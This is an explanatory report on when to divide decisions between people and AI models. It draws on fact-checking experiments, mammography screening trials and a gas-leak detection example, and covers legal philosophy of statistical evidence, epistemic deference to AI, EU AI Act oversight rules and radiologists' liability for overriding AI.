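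When the AI's probability was 50%, people were right 62% of the time, so their own judgment added information. But when it was below 33% or above 69%, they did worse than if they had followed the AI. The main reason was overconfidence in their own findings. Of the statements people called definitely false, 29% were true. The researchers estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, compared with only 0.1 for correcting people's distrust of the AI.

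The curve also shows whether people should see exact probabilities. It was roughly convex, sagging in the middle. People were right about 73% of the time when told 24%, and 79% when told 81%. If a screen showed about 52% for an equal mix of these cases, people would be right only about 63% of the time, based on the curve. Merging low and high probabilities therefore does harm, but merging similar ones does very little harm.

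In September 2024, about 2,000 other people judged 40 statements each, eight under each of five policies. The predictions come from the first experiment.

| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest and see its probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without its probability | 74.8% | 74.7% |
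| People decide everything and see one of three levels (a "stoplight") | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide everything and see the exact probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything without the AI | 67.3% | 68.9% |

The AI alone was right 73.3% of the time. Selective automation, in which the AI decides only the cases it is confident about, therefore beat both the AI alone and people with the AI's advice. Showing people the AI's probability in the remaining cases added 0.2 points, which could be due to chance. The AI is unsure in those cases, so its probability gives people little information. The stoplight did about as well as exact probabilities, although its three messages were probabilities (24%, 57% and 81%), not colours.

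Selective automation also saved a lot of time. People spent an average of 45 seconds per statement when they decided every statement themselves and saw the AI's probability. When the AI decided some of the statements, the average fell to 20 seconds if people saw the probability for the rest and 16 seconds if they didn't, with automated statements counted as zero seconds.

The method assumes that accuracy depends only on the probability people are told, not on the mix of cases behind it. This wasn't quite true. People without the AI did 1.6 points better than predicted, probably because statements that were easy for the AI were also easy for them. In the fact-checking task, people's own assessments were only weakly correlated with the AI's when true and false statements were considered separately. The assumption is more doubtful for radiologists, who look at the same image as their AI.

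### What happens when the model improves

Because V describes people rather than a particular AI, Agarwal and colleagues could estimate the effect of a better model without recruiting anyone. They collected probabilities for 5,000 statements from GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, with web search. The model alone was right 86.4% of the time, and the best division of statements between people and the model would raise this to only 86.7%. People would still decide 13.9% of the statements, but mostly ones where they were barely better than the model. Letting people decide every statement with the model's advice would lower accuracy to 83.0%.

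People therefore add almost nothing on this task. Even the small gain is uncertain, because the researchers checked 20 of Sol's apparent errors and found that the database's answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of them.

The same need not happen where people have private information. Sol can search the same web as the participants, so a better model can find nearly everything they would. But a leak model that gets better at interpreting pressure and flow still has no information about the smell at the compressor. As long as some leaks barely change the model's inputs, the smell will help people distinguish between hours to which the model has to give the same score.

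The plant would also have to weigh errors by how much harm they do, instead of measuring only accuracy. In the log of 1,000 hours with a 2% score, always saying "no leak" is right 980 times, while an operator who reports a leak whenever she smells gas is right 898 times. Based on accuracy alone, the plant should ignore her. But if a missed leak is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, ignoring her is as bad as 380 false alarms, and following her is as bad as 174. The method still works if the plant estimates the average harm from people's errors at each score instead of the share of correct decisions.

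### Should people and AI have separate roles?

In a 2025 editorial, Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard and Eric Topol of Scripps Research argued that radiologists and AI should usually do separate parts of the work. Rajpurkar said radiologists "don't know when to trust AI and when to trust themselves" (Radiological Society of North America, *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*). The two researchers blame merged workflows for both automation neglect (discounting the AI's output) and automation bias (relying on it too much), according to Radiology Business (*Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’*).

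Several ways of dividing the work between an AI and a radiologist have been suggested. The AI could start, for example by gathering the patient's history, and leave the interpretation to the radiologist. The radiologist could instead read the image and leave the report to the AI. Or a clinic could assign some cases to the AI alone, some to radiologists alone, and the rest to both. A hospital might use one arrangement at night and another when teaching trainees.

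The fact-checking results support allocating cases, but the editorial proposes a framework without testing it. Allocating cases also still requires judgment about the model. An operator who checks only the hours when the model is unsure has to know that leaks are more common in those hours than in general, or she will dismiss too many faint smells.

*Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, a German simulation, shows how much accuracy can depend on which cases the AI decides. When the AI decided every case alone, its sensitivity was 2.6 percentage points below a radiologist's and its specificity 2.0 points below. When it decided only the 63% of cases where its confidence was high, and a radiologist decided the rest, sensitivity was 2.6 points above the radiologist's and specificity 1.0 point above.

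In PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites, the AI tagged 56.7% of mammograms as normal in the radiologist's list. For the 1.5% it rated most suspicious, a "safety net" alert appeared if the radiologist had judged the mammogram unsuspicious. The alert marked the suspicious area and prompted a second look, but the radiologist still made the decision.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that detection was 17.6% higher with the AI, while recalls were 2.5% lower, a difference that could be due to chance. Among the women screened with the AI, the safety net led to 541 recalls, of which 204 (more than one in three) resulted in a cancer diagnosis. Radiologists also recalled 1,905 women whose mammograms the AI had tagged as normal, and 20 of them (about one in 95) had cancer.

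The researchers estimate that if nobody had read the mammograms the AI tagged as normal, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without the AI, with 15% fewer recalls and 56.7% fewer readings. But radiologists chose when to use the AI, and some used it mainly for easy cases. The researchers corrected for this statistically, which is less convincing than random assignment. Much of the increase in detection also came from growths that had not yet spread into surrounding tissue, and some of these might never have caused harm.

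The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. In the AI group, one radiologist read most of the mammograms, and two read those with the AI's highest score. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that this group had a cancer detection rate of 6.4 per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading, and required 44.2% fewer readings.

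*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's follow-up. The rate of interval cancers with AI met the trial's standard for being no worse than without it. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for those that hadn't spread, which matters because finding harmless cancers can inflate sensitivity.

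MASAI is the strongest evidence that a programme can save human effort by using a model's score to decide which cases get more of it. It doesn't show that a model should decide alone, because a radiologist read every mammogram. It also can't separate the benefit of sorting mammograms by risk from the benefit of the AI's advice, because radiologists saw the AI's marks on the higher-risk mammograms.

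A Spanish study went further and let the AI clear low-risk mammograms without a human reader. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that this cut radiologists' work by 63.6% among 31,301 women. Cancer detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 and recalls from 4.8% to 5.5%, or about seven extra recalls for each extra cancer. Radiologists read the remaining mammograms with AI support, which may explain both increases.

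Dividing cases by confidence works only if the model's confidence means something. RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes a Dutch system that gives each mammogram a probability of cancer and a separate measure of uncertainty. The best measure was the entropy of the AI's average score for the most suspicious region. For a probability *p*, entropy is

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*),

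which is 1 when *p* is 50% and about 0.29 when *p* is 5%. If the uncertainty was low, the AI decided. Otherwise two radiologists read the mammogram.

The researchers chose the thresholds on half of 41,469 past examinations and tested them on the other half. The AI decided 38% of the cases, which reduced the radiologists' workload by the same share. The detection rate was 6.6 per 1,000 instead of 6.7, and the recall rate was 23.6 instead of 23.9. The AI's AUC was 0.96 when it was certain and 0.87 when it wasn't, so its certainty measure did identify the cases where it was more reliable. The test used old examinations from one Dutch city, and thresholds can shift in live use, as Kelly and colleagues found when they had to reset theirs.

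### When a quick check beats an argument

None of these rules produces new evidence about the case, but in the plant, a handheld gas meter does. Suppose an operator smells gas when the model's estimate is 2%, at a plant where leaks with low scores are hard to smell. There were leaks in 6 of 104 such hours, so her report raises the risk to 5.8%. The threshold for calling the emergency crew is 5%, and she and a colleague in the control room could argue for some time about whether her report justifies the call.

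If the meter detects 95% of leaks, it gives a positive reading in 5.7 of the 6 hours with a leak. If it also gives false alarms in 2% of the other 98 hours, that adds about 2 positive readings. A positive reading therefore raises the risk to 5.7/7.7, or 74%, and a negative one lowers it to 0.3%. After a positive reading, the operator should call the crew and shut down the unit, for which the threshold is 20%. After a negative one, the risk is too low to justify even another walk to the compressor.

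The check settles what to do even if the two never agree on the starting risk. If she thinks the risk is 14% and he thinks it is 3%, a positive reading raises their estimates to 89% and 60%, and a negative one lowers them to 0.8% and 0.2%. Both starting figures fall between about 0.5% and 16%, the range in which a positive reading justifies a shutdown and a negative one justifies doing nothing more.

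Checking first has a large benefit for the effort it takes. If a needless call-out counts as a loss of 1 and a missed leak as 19, always calling the crew gives a total loss of 98 over the 104 hours, and never calling gives 114. Checking first and calling only after a positive reading gives a loss of about 8, from 2 needless call-outs and an average of 0.3 missed leaks. Each check is therefore worth making if its effort counts as less than about 0.9 of a needless call-out.

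Delay is one drawback of waiting for the meter. In this example, calling at once is better only if waiting would make a real leak at least about four-fifths as harmful as a missed one. That could be true if gas is filling a room, and there is no reason to wait if gas is jetting from a cracked flange.

The meter also has to be unlikely to make the same mistakes as the operator. If both respond to gas drifting over from the plant next door, the meter might give a false alarm in 30% of the hours with a false smell, rather than 2%. A positive reading would then raise the risk to only 16%, which is too low for a shutdown. The plant should test its meter in hours when someone has reported a smell, because the meter's error rate in clean air is a poor guide to its error rate in those hours.

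A panel that looks again at the same mammogram is partly in this position, though in Aberdeen even a brief second look was worthwhile. An ultrasound or a biopsy gives much better evidence, but it requires recalling the patient, so a screening programme can't order one as freely as a plant can send someone with a meter.

### Keeping a record of overrides

A rule that works this year may not work after the model or the plant changes. To find out, the plant can log each override with the model's score, the operator's reason, what she did and whether there was a leak. Suppose operators called the crew 160 times in a year when the model's estimate was 2%, and the log looks like this:

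| Operator's reason | Overrides | Leaks found |
|---|---|---|
| Strong smell | 40 | 18 |
| Frozen or faulty instrument | 20 | 3 |
| Dislikes the shape of the pressure curve | 100 | 2 |

Leaks were far more common than 2% when operators cited a strong smell, so the developers should add smell as an input to the model. After that, a smell alone is no longer a reason to override it. The faulty instruments need repairs and an automatic warning when a reading stops changing. When operators overrode the model because of the pressure curve, they found leaks at exactly the rate the model predicted, so the curve appears to add no information beyond the model's estimate.

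Two leaks in 100 calls is weak evidence, since the true rate could plausibly be as high as 7%. The plant could require a meter reading before anyone calls the crew on such a hunch, rather than ban these overrides. It would lose little if the hunches are worthless, and it would collect the data to find out whether they are.

The log also has to cover decisions that nobody would otherwise follow up, or it will have the same selective labels problem as the bail records. Someone should check with the meter after every dismissed alarm and after a random sample of the hours when the operator took no action.

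Breast screening so far has only partial records of the reasons for dismissing a model's alerts and of the outcomes. De Vries and colleagues have the reasons but not yet the outcomes. In PRAIM, radiologists saw 2,233 safety-net alerts and rejected 1,156 of them. The researchers plan to use two to three years of follow-up to find out whether those rejections were right.

A plant that has recorded outcomes for all kinds of decisions can use those records to choose which hours to leave to the model, as well as to grade past overrides. Agarwal and colleagues point out that V can be estimated from ordinary records, without an experiment, if people saw the model's score when they decided. The plant could recalculate the curve every year and adjust those hours. When it retrains the model, it should use the leaks that people found, not the operators' decisions, or the model will learn to repeat the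 operators' mistakes.

A plant should limit overrides based on weak reasons before it takes the right to override away from operators with poor records. Judging an operator requires far more data than judging a reason, because each operator makes only a few overrides a year. Even the bail study had too little data to rank individual judges.

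## Are there reasons other than accuracy to let the person decide?

Courts don't judge evidence only by how much it changes the odds. They will often hold a company liable because a witness saw something, but not because of a statistic that makes the company's fault just as probable. So far, this report has treated the smell and the model's estimate only as evidence that changes the odds of a leak, which implies that whoever estimates the odds better should decide.

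### The Blue Bus

*Merely Statistical Evidence and the Principle of Indifference* gives a standard example. A bus hits a pedestrian, and nobody can tell which company it came from. The Blue Bus company runs 80 of the 100 buses on the route, and the Red Bus company runs the other 20. In a civil case the plaintiff only has to show that her claim is more probable than not, and 80% is well above half. Most people still think a court should not hold Blue Bus liable.

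Suppose each company operates 50 buses, and a witness who identifies either colour correctly 80% of the time says the bus was blue. The probability that it was blue is again 80%, as in the taxicab problem with equal fleets. A court would normally accept her testimony.

The puzzle comes from a real case, which the philosopher Martin Smith recounts in *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?* (2018). In February 1941, a bus in Winthrop, Massachusetts, forced Betty Smith to swerve into a parked car. She didn't get a clear look at the bus, but only one company, Rapid Transit, ran a line on that street. She sued Rapid Transit and lost, and the state's highest court held on appeal that "mathematical chances" in her favour were not enough.

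### What the witness adds

Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, argued that a market share lacks the right causal connection with the accident. If the bus was blue, its colour explains why the witness thinks it looked blue, but the accident has no such link to the size of the fleet. Evidence can also have a causal connection if it concerns something that helped cause the accident. In one of Thomson's examples, a cab company gives its drivers a party that turns into a drunken brawl, which would help to explain why one of them forced a motorist off the road that night. Some statistics have a causal connection too. If the racial makeup of a firm's workforce differs sharply from that of the local population, this suggests an intention to discriminate, which would also explain why the firm rejected a particular applicant.

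Thomson thought this mattered because a verdict shouldn't be right by luck. Suppose two men independently shoot at a third, one with 95 pellets and the other with five, and a single pellet kills him. The probability that it came from the first man's gun is 95%. If a jury convicts the first man of murder on that basis and he did fire the fatal pellet, the jury is right only by luck.

Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, explain the difference by asking what would have happened if the bus had been red. The witness would probably not have called it blue, so a verdict based on her word is sensitive to the truth. Blue Bus would still have had 80% of the buses, so a court relying on its market share would have found against it anyway.

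They don't think courts should value sensitivity for its own sake. A parent choosing a legal system for her children would want the one less likely to convict an innocent person, even if the other's verdicts had a better philosophical basis. Preferring the less accurate system would be "epistemological fetishism". They distrust bare statistics because of the incentives that convicting on them creates. Suppose only ten of the 1,000 people at a stadium bought tickets. If a court would convict anyone there on that figure alone, buying a ticket won't protect John, so he has no legal reason to buy one. As Ross points out in *Recent work on the proof paradox* (2020), John could still protect himself by keeping proof of purchase.

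Smith objects that a court can't tell whether testimony is sensitive. A witness with a secret grudge might have blamed Blue Bus whatever she saw, but a court that has no hint of this is right to accept her evidence. He proposes asking whether an error would need an explanation. If the witness is wrong, there must be one, such as a lie, a hallucination or a false logo, whereas none is needed if the bus was one of the 20 Red ones.

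Smith's standard has the awkward consequence that a DNA match alone can't justify a conviction, because a coincidental match needs no special explanation. Suppose the police search a database and find a man whose DNA matches a sample from a crime scene, but have no other evidence against him. In Ross's version of the case, the probability of error is one in ten million. Smith accepts that the conflict between his standard and such convictions could count against the standard as well as against the convictions.

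### The witness is a statistic too

The obvious reply to all three accounts is that the witness's reliability is also a statistic. Ten of every 50 buses she calls blue are red, the same proportion as on the original route, where 20 of the 100 buses are red. Enoch and colleagues make this point when they set out the puzzle.

Thomson answers that we can use statistics to judge how confident to be that a causal connection exists, but they don't replace the connection. The more often red buses look blue to the witness, the less sure we should be that a blue bus caused her belief. Smith similarly argues that attaching a percentage to testimony doesn't make it the same kind of evidence as a market share, because an error in the testimony would still need explaining.

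These answers show that the two kinds of evidence differ, but not that a witness is more accurate, which Thomson never claimed. Errors can be very common even if each has an explanation. When an operator reports a smell and there is no leak, the smell usually has an explanation, such as venting or the plant next door, yet most of the smells operators reported at a 2% score were false alarms. Smith allows for this and suggests keeping a probability threshold alongside his own standard.

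### Convicting someone and closing a valve

An operator who closes a valve isn't accusing anyone, and gas doesn't respond to incentives. Enoch and colleagues say that using statistics to take precautions against harm may not arouse suspicion at all. For example, it is rational to avoid a deli's sandwiches because of its questionable record, even without evidence about today's batch.

An operator also has options that a court lacks. Ross notes that an individual can act on a belief that something is probably true, while a court must treat the defendant as either guilty or not guilty. The operator can choose between walking to the compressor, making an emergency call and shutting down, depending on the risk, without concluding that there is a leak.

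Thomson's reasoning supports treating the valve differently from a criminal case. She compares the loss from acting on a claim that turns out to be false with the loss from failing to act on one that turns out to be true. The more the first loss exceeds the second, the surer we must be that we have more than good odds. Punishing an innocent person is much worse than letting a guilty one go, so criminal courts should be very sure they have more than that. At the plant, a missed leak is 19 times as bad as a needless call-out, so there is little reason to require more than a high enough risk.

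Suppose the plant never called the crew based on the model's estimate alone. Over 100 hours with an estimated leak risk of 14% each, it would miss 14 leaks, which together are as bad as 266 needless call-outs. Calling the crew every time would produce only 86 needless call-outs. These figures are the same whether the 14% comes from a model or from a person's sense of smell.

The model's estimate is also less like a market share than it first appears, because it is causally connected to the leak. Escaping gas lowers the pressure, which raises the score. The score fails to respond only to leaks that barely change the readings, which is why a smell adds so much information when the score is low. The plant's overall base rate of 1% is much more like the Blue Bus market share. Schmidt, Sesing-Wagenpfeil and Köhl (2023), in *Bare statistical evidence and the legitimacy of software-based judicial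 decisions*, likewise argue that some probabilities computed by software are more than bare statistics, although they see problems with software that predicts reoffending.

The courts' reasons do apply when the plant wants to punish someone. Suppose eight of its ten night operators skip their rounds, and a leak goes unnoticed on a night when nobody knows whether the operator on duty made hers. The manager can use the 80% figure as a reason to send a second person round every night. But if he disciplines the operator because of it, he may be punishing one of the two who make their rounds, and he gives all ten less reason to do so.

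Courts sometimes accept statistics when they can't get better evidence. According to Ross, British courts have held employers responsible for asbestos-related disease based on the added risk, and some American courts have divided liability for a harmful drug among its makers by market share. Ross defends relying on statistics alone in some cases. The preference for a witness is therefore a weak reason to put the operator in charge of the valve.

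### Should the operator set her own reasons aside?

One argument against letting the person decide is based on authority. The political philosopher Joseph Raz held that a legitimate authority's instructions replace some of a person's own reasons for acting. In 2012 the philosopher Linda Zagzebski applied this idea to belief, arguing that when an authority is more likely to be right than I am, its judgment should replace my other reasons instead of being added to them.

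The argument is strongest when the person and the model have the same information. If an operator overrules a more accurate model because she reads the same pressure curve differently, she will be wrong more often than right, like the clinicians in Meehl's comparisons.

Jennifer Lackey and other philosophers reject this view. If a person's own reasons no longer count, she has no way to notice that the authority has gone badly wrong. Lackey would treat an expert as an adviser. The expert's opinion can be very strong evidence, but the person still weighs it against her other evidence.

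In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Benjamin Lange accepts that some AI systems are reliable enough to count as authorities. But he argues that the objections to replacing one's own reasons with an authority's judgment are stronger when the authority is an AI, because its workings are opaque. He prefers to treat an AI's output as one part of the total evidence, partly because this keeps people thinking and so preserves their skills.

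Under the total-evidence view, the operator should follow Bayes' rule and raise her estimate from 2% to 14% when she notices the smell. If the model's estimate replaced all her reasons, she would stay at 2% even when she knows something the model doesn't.

Raz's idea needn't lead to that mistake, because an authority's instruction is supposed to replace only some of a person's reasons, most naturally those the authority has already taken into account. The model has used the pressure curve but not the smell, so its estimate should replace her impression of the curve, while the smell still counts. The sales manager who adjusts a formula's forecast only for a promotion does the same.

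The two views then give nearly the same advice about a working model, and differ mainly when it fails. An operator who has set aside her own reading of the flow has no reason to ask why it hasn't changed since two in the morning. But people often weigh evidence badly, as the radiologists with chest X-rays did, so "follow the model" can be a better instruction than "weigh everything", even if weighing everything is the ideal way to form a belief. The same is true of a collision alert, because pilots have no time to weigh the evidence.

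Philosophers also disagree about whether a machine can be an authority. We usually think of an authority as someone who has beliefs and intends to share them, which probably isn't true of present AI systems. Rico Hauswald, who writes about "artificial epistemic authorities", favours a broader concept that can cover both people and some AI systems. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* places him among those who revise human-centred concepts to suit AI. In *Experts or Authorities?*, Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024) reply that high accuracy doesn't give a system genuine expertise, which they think requires understanding.

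The operator doesn't need to resolve this dispute. Nobody thinks a gas meter understands gas, yet she should trust its readings as far as its record justifies. The practical difference between the model and a human expert is that she can ask the expert whether he has allowed for the smell. If the model only prints "2%", she can't tell whether the figure accounts for the smell, so the plant has to list the model's inputs on the screen.

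### What EU law requires

Someone also has to answer for the decision. In the European Commission's text, *Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These are systems whose uses could seriously affect health, safety or fundamental rights. The people in charge must be able to understand a system's limits, watch for faults, interpret its output and stop it safely.

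They must also be able to decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. This rule sets no criteria for when they should do so, and it doesn't require a person to decide every case. The rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, is stricter. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, with exceptions for some police, migration, border and asylum uses.

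Article 14 also says that overseers must be able to remain aware of automation bias. It doesn't mention under-reliance, although the radiologists reading chest X-rays gave the AI's predictions far too little weight. A general warning against over-reliance could lead people like them to give the predictions even less weight.

The power to override suits a plant where people have minutes to check. It would be dangerous in a system like TCAS, where one crew's override can defeat the other crew's evasive maneuver. Article 14 allows for such differences because it requires only measures that are "appropriate and proportionate" to the circumstances.

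These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The National Law Review reports both dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

### Blamed for overruling the AI

The right to override is worth less if exercising it is risky for the person. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues tested this in 2025 by asking 1,334 American adults to judge a radiologist in an imaginary lawsuit. In one case, the radiologist failed to detect bleeding in a stroke patient's brain, and in the other, he missed an abnormality in the chest of a patient who died after delayed treatment (Brown University, 2025).

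The researchers randomly varied what participants learned about AI. In one version the radiologist had no AI. In the others, an AI had either missed the abnormality too or correctly flagged it, and some participants also learned how often the AI made mistakes.

According to AZmed, a company that sells radiology AI, 72.9% of participants judged against the radiologist when he missed something the AI had flagged. Penn State reports that participants were less likely to hold him liable when the AI had made the same mistake. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein warns that missing something an AI finds could be worse for a radiologist than having no AI at all.

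Some extra blame may be fair, since the radiologist dismissed a warning. But jurors see only the one flag that was right, not the many false alarms the radiologist was right to dismiss. At a plant where most alarms are false, dismissing one after a quick look could be reasonable, yet it would sound reckless to someone who knew only that the alarm had sounded and gas had escaped.

This may explain why participants judged the radiologist less severely when they learned the AI's error rates, a finding reported in AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* 2 Minute Medicine explains that one of these rates was the false discovery rate, the share of an AI's flags that are wrong.

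The order of work also affected how participants judged the radiologist. In a follow-up with 282 participants, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, he made the same wrong decision in both versions of the case. Nearly 75% of participants thought he had failed in his duty of care if he reviewed the scan only once, compared with 53% if he reviewed it both before and after receiving the AI's result. Recording an observation before seeing the estimate may therefore protect a person legally as well as keep her evidence independent of it.

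In both experiments, people judged a short written account. Real jurors would hear expert witnesses and argue with one another, so the percentages may not carry over to a courtroom. But a radiologist who expects jurors to judge as the participants did has a reason to change her decisions, even if she is wrong about the jurors.

Suppose a radiologist examines a spot that the AI has flagged and correctly puts the risk of cancer at 2%. If a missed cancer is 25 times as bad for patients as a needless recall, she should recall only women whose risk is above 1/26, or 3.8%, and dismiss this flag. But if the fear of a lawsuit makes a missed cancer 65 times as bad for her as a needless recall, her threshold falls to 1/66, or 1.5%. She then follows the AI and recalls the woman, even though she still puts the risk at 2%.

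Liability can also make people defer to a model that raises no alarm. The operator who smells gas when the model's score is 2% should put the risk at 14% and call the emergency crew, because that is above the 5% threshold for calling. But if her managers tolerate needless call-outs when the score was high and blame her for them when it was low, a needless call-out might count four times as much for her as before. Her personal threshold would then rise to 4/23, or 17%, and she wouldn't call, even though she had judged the risk correctly. If there were a leak, she could defend herself by pointing to the model's low score.

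Her managers could remove much of this pressure by judging each override by the risk at the time. An operator who always calls at a 14% risk would find, on average, 14 leaks in every 100 call-outs, so the 86 needless ones would not be evidence of poor judgment. Managers can see this in the override log if they use it to check the rule and don't treat each false alarm as a fault.
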